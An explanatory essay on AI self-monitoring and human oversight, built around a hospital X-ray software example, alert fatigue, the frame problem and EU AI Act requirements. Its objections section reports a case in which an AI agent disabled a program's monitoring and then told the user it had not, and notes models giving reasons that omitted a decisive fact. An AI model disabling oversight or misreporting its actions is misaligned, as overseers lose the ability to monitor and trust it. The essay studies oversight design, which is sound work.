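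People also lose concentration. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, an interdisciplinary framework for human oversight, that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding staff who accept the AI's output quickly.

A system may also have information about its own reliability that nobody else has. In the experiments on explanations described earlier, language models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers of the explanations could. Ji and colleagues argue that developers should design and evaluate a capable model and its self-monitoring together, rather than treat self-monitoring as an optional extra.

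### Objections and replies

A monitor may share the blind spots of the system it monitors. Suppose a hospital's software misreads 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays, and its own confidence scores flag 40 of them as doubtful. The hospital adds a second check that also catches 80% of errors. If the two checks fail independently, the second catches 8 of the remaining 10 errors and only 2 get through. If they have the same blind spots, all 10 get through.

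The usual response is to train the monitor on different data. This works only if the data differ in a relevant way. If the original system was trained on adults, a monitor trained on adults in another city would probably be no better with infants.

A self-report can also be false, which is a reason to check it from outside. For example, language models gave reasons for loan decisions but left out a fact that had changed the decision. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October report by OpenAI that an AI agent had removed a program's monitoring and then told the user that it hadn't.

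Training a system to be cautious may only teach it to hedge everywhere. The right threshold for a warning, like the threshold for abstaining described earlier, depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If an error without a warning is nine times as bad as a needless warning, the system should warn whenever the chance of error is above 10%. But if training doesn't penalize needless warnings, the best policy is to warn about every answer that could be wrong. The BODHI prompt had a similar effect, leading one model to ask questions in almost every reply.

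Developers can penalise needless warnings, but they can't determine the right penalty from the data, because it depends on how a doctor would otherwise have used the time spent on those warnings.

Even an honest, well-trained monitor can produce too many warnings for people to take seriously. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the software's errors and, by mistake, 10% of its right answers:

| Errors per 1,000 X-rays | Errors flagged | Needless warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
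|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The monitor is equally good in both rows. Its warnings become less believable because the software has improved, so after an upgrade, doctors may start to ignore a monitor they used to trust. The hospital could then switch the monitor off, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts after nurses complained.

A higher threshold would cut needless warnings but let more errors through. A hospital can also send warnings to different places. For example, it can report a gradual decline in image quality to technicians each week and reserve the doctor's screen for warnings that affect the current patient.

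Warnings can also shift blame. If the software warns an inexperienced doctor on a night shift that its score is unreliable for infants, and the doctor then makes a mistake, the hospital can say the doctor was warned. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of arrangement an illusion of human control, since the person has the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. Adding a second overseer doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread between the two and that each could wait for the other to act.

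The hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who acts on each kind of warning and what that person may do. If nobody present can act on a warning, it should go to someone who can.

### Problems that nobody thought to include

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, makes a more general objection. Every prediction depends on a limited set of variables and categories that somebody chose, which Fauriat calls the frame. In symbols,

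Pr(Y) = Σ Pr(Y | X = x) × Pr(X = x),

where Y is the outcome and X stands for the conditions in the model. For the X-ray software, Y might be disease and X the patterns in the image. If nobody included the patient's age among the conditions, the sum has no term for it. The missing information, Fauriat writes, "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear at all".

Fauriat illustrates this with an old philosophical example about a turkey. A farmer feeds the turkey every morning, and each meal makes it more confident that the next will come. Its confidence is highest just before the farmer kills it for a holiday dinner. The turkey made no mistake with its data, but the data contained nothing about holidays.

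Designers can add a check, such as one for the patient's age, but somebody has to choose that check too. A monitor that checks age, sharpness and missing values will not detect that the image belongs to another patient. A committee could review the list of checks, but its review would depend on its members' own ideas of what might go wrong. Fauriat concludes that no procedure can escape this regress, since any procedure for judging a frame is itself a frame.

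The problem gets worse as results pass from one system to the next. Fauriat describes engineering projects in which each team treats the previous team's output as fact, when it was a prediction that held only under certain assumptions. The same could happen in a hospital. A score of 88% may be reasonable on the assumption that the patient is an adult, but that assumption is lost once the score reaches a list that ranks patients by urgency.

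*The frame problem in quantitative practice* makes a conceptual argument without experiments, and Fauriat discloses that Claude generated its prose. Its central point seems right, but it is a weak argument against self-monitoring in particular because it applies equally to human overseers. Fauriat also accepts that some frames are better than others. An age check would have helped the four-month-old girl even though the list of checks would still have been incomplete.

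By the argument above, the absence of a warning does not prove that nothing is wrong. According to Fauriat, new considerations have to come from outside the system, such as from another observer. Fauriat recommends asking people to imagine in advance how a system might fail, and having critics attack it. A hospital could also have a radiologist read a random sample of the X-rays that no check flagged. The hospital would not need a list of expected problems to choose the sample, but the radiologist would still have to recognise any errors.

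### A combined design

These replies suggest a design in which the system reports on itself but nobody has to rely on that report alone. Suppose an EU hospital uses the adult X-ray software on 1,000 patients a week, and the four-month-old girl arrives at night, when the only doctor on duty is inexperienced.

The software should first report its score, along with a record of how often that score has been right for similar patients. The hospital has no such record for infants, so for them the software should report that fact instead of a score. Every report should also list any information that was missing or that the software filled in.

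A separate monitor then checks the case using other data. It can withhold the score based on the girl's age alone, which is in the hospital's records. A more ambitious monitor could include a model trained on X-rays from a children's hospital to judge whether the marked area is normal for an infant. The monitor should run where the software can't change it and send its results straight to the hospital.

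The warning now has to reach someone who can use it. According to Gaube and colleagues, that person must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and intervention must be possible in the circumstances. The night doctor has the authority to reject the software's finding but can't read an infant's chest X-ray well enough to replace it with their own. The hospital should therefore send the image to a paediatric radiologist on call. If none is available, the doctor has to proceed as if the software had given no result, and a radiologist should read the X-ray as soon as possible.

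The hospital has to set aside time for all this. With 50 errors in 1,000 X-rays, the monitor in the table produces 135 warnings a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take a radiologist about 11 hours. If the hospital can spare only six hours, the radiologist can read 72 of the flagged X-rays, and the hospital has to raise the threshold or find more staff. Otherwise the radiologist will rush the reviews.

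The hospital can also change when doctors see the software's answer, for example by hiding it until they have entered a first reading. Ji and colleagues cite research on "cognitive forcing", which means making people think about a case before they accept advice. Such designs can reduce overreliance, but they take more effort and may slow the work down.

Next, the hospital should keep a log that records, for each X-ray, the software's output, any warnings, who saw them, what that person decided and, later, the confirmed diagnosis. The hospital can then work out which warnings are usually right and show doctors how their past decisions turned out.

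The log also has to cover X-rays without warnings, or the hospital will never learn what the monitor misses. In the example, 865 X-rays a week carry no warning, and 10 of them contain errors. If a radiologist rereads 50 of the 865 at random each week, the hospital will find about 17 of these errors in 30 weeks. It can then estimate, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses between about 5 and 15 errors a week. The rereading would take the radiologist about four more hours a week.

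Someone has to review the log as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight checks single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. In their radiology example, a radiologist overrides a wrong result and a clinical safety officer reviews emerging patterns. A governance committee can then limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it for some uses and report the problem to the vendor. If the log contained repeated errors on infants, the committee could block the software for everyone under 19 or, if it still worked well for older children, just for infants.

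Finally, the hospital should test the monitor regularly on X-rays with known diagnoses that neither the software nor the monitor has learned from. The set should include infants, blurred images and records with a wrong age, along with many ordinary X-rays to reveal needless warnings. A test with few infants can rule out only high miss rates. A monitor that misses one infant in ten would still flag all 30 infants in a test about 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. To rule out a miss rate of 1% with similar confidence, the hospital would need about 300 infants and no misses. It should repeat the test whenever the software, the monitor or the X-ray equipment changes.

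### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested several parts of this design separately, but the combination remains a proposal:

| Part | Tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The system's report | Confidence scores in experiments, with the best results when the scores were sensitive and people learned the right answers | Reporting how often a score has been right for similar patients |
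| A separate monitor | Detection of changes in past hospital records; outside controls on language models answering test questions | A monitor built from other data that warns doctors as they work |
| A person who can override | Screening trials in which a risk score determined how many radiologists read a scan | Matching the overseers' hours, skills and authority to the warnings |
| A log of warnings and outcomes | Immediate feedback in laboratory tasks | Regular feedback to doctors from a hospital's own log |
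| Tests on known cases | One-off tests of individual detectors | Regular tests of the monitor and the people who receive its warnings |

Recent work on oversight design is at an early stage. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. This showed that the template was workable and could expose gaps, such as unclear responsibilities in hiring, but not that the resulting oversight prevents harm.

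Participants in a study by Faas and colleagues built paper models of the screens they would like to use. They wanted a clear role, insight into what the AI can do and how it decides, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers and the AI. Paper models can't show whether these features would help overseers catch more errors. Still, the requests suggest a weakness in any design that gives people only a queue of warnings, because an overseer who finds the job pointless may do it badly, even with enough time and authority.

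### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses affected, and medical devices among the products:

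| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product safety law, such as those in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers (the companies that supply them) and deployers (the organisations that use them) must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

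Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The absence of infants from the data would probably count as a gap in software sold for patients of all ages, but perhaps not in software sold only for adults.

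The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups and describe the input data it needs. The risks include those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Using software made for adults on a child during a busy night shift is arguably such misuse, and if so, the provider would have to disclose the danger.

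The European Commission's *Article 14* on human oversight requires providers to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and allows exceptions to that requirement.

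The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning while in use, its developers must also limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next.

None of these four articles requires self-monitoring. Providers must make oversight possible, but Article 14 lets them do so through system features, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A system that warns about its own doubtful answers could help a provider comply, and so could clear instructions and trained staff. But instructions alone can fail, as when the X-ray software scored the four-month-old girl despite its stated age limit.

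The rules for medical devices may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements in these articles because product safety law already gives equal or better protection. A hospital buying X-ray software now therefore can't know exactly which of the Act's requirements the software will have to meet in 2028.

The 2026 amendments do make it easier to monitor bias, in the sense of unequal treatment. Article 4a lets providers and deployers, including deployers of high-risk systems such as lenders, process sensitive data like records of ethnicity. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, won't do. This could give a fairness monitor the group data that many organisations lack. But they have to delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period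 ends, whichever comes first, so the permission suits a single audit better than a monitor that has to run for years.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's emphasis on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance. For example, a software company can warn doctors about automation bias, but it can't add another radiologist to a hospital's night shift.

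In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. They advise developers to consider how well the person and the model perform as a team, not just how well the model performs alone, and to make it possible to monitor models in real use. The principles are not binding, and none calls for a model to assess itself.
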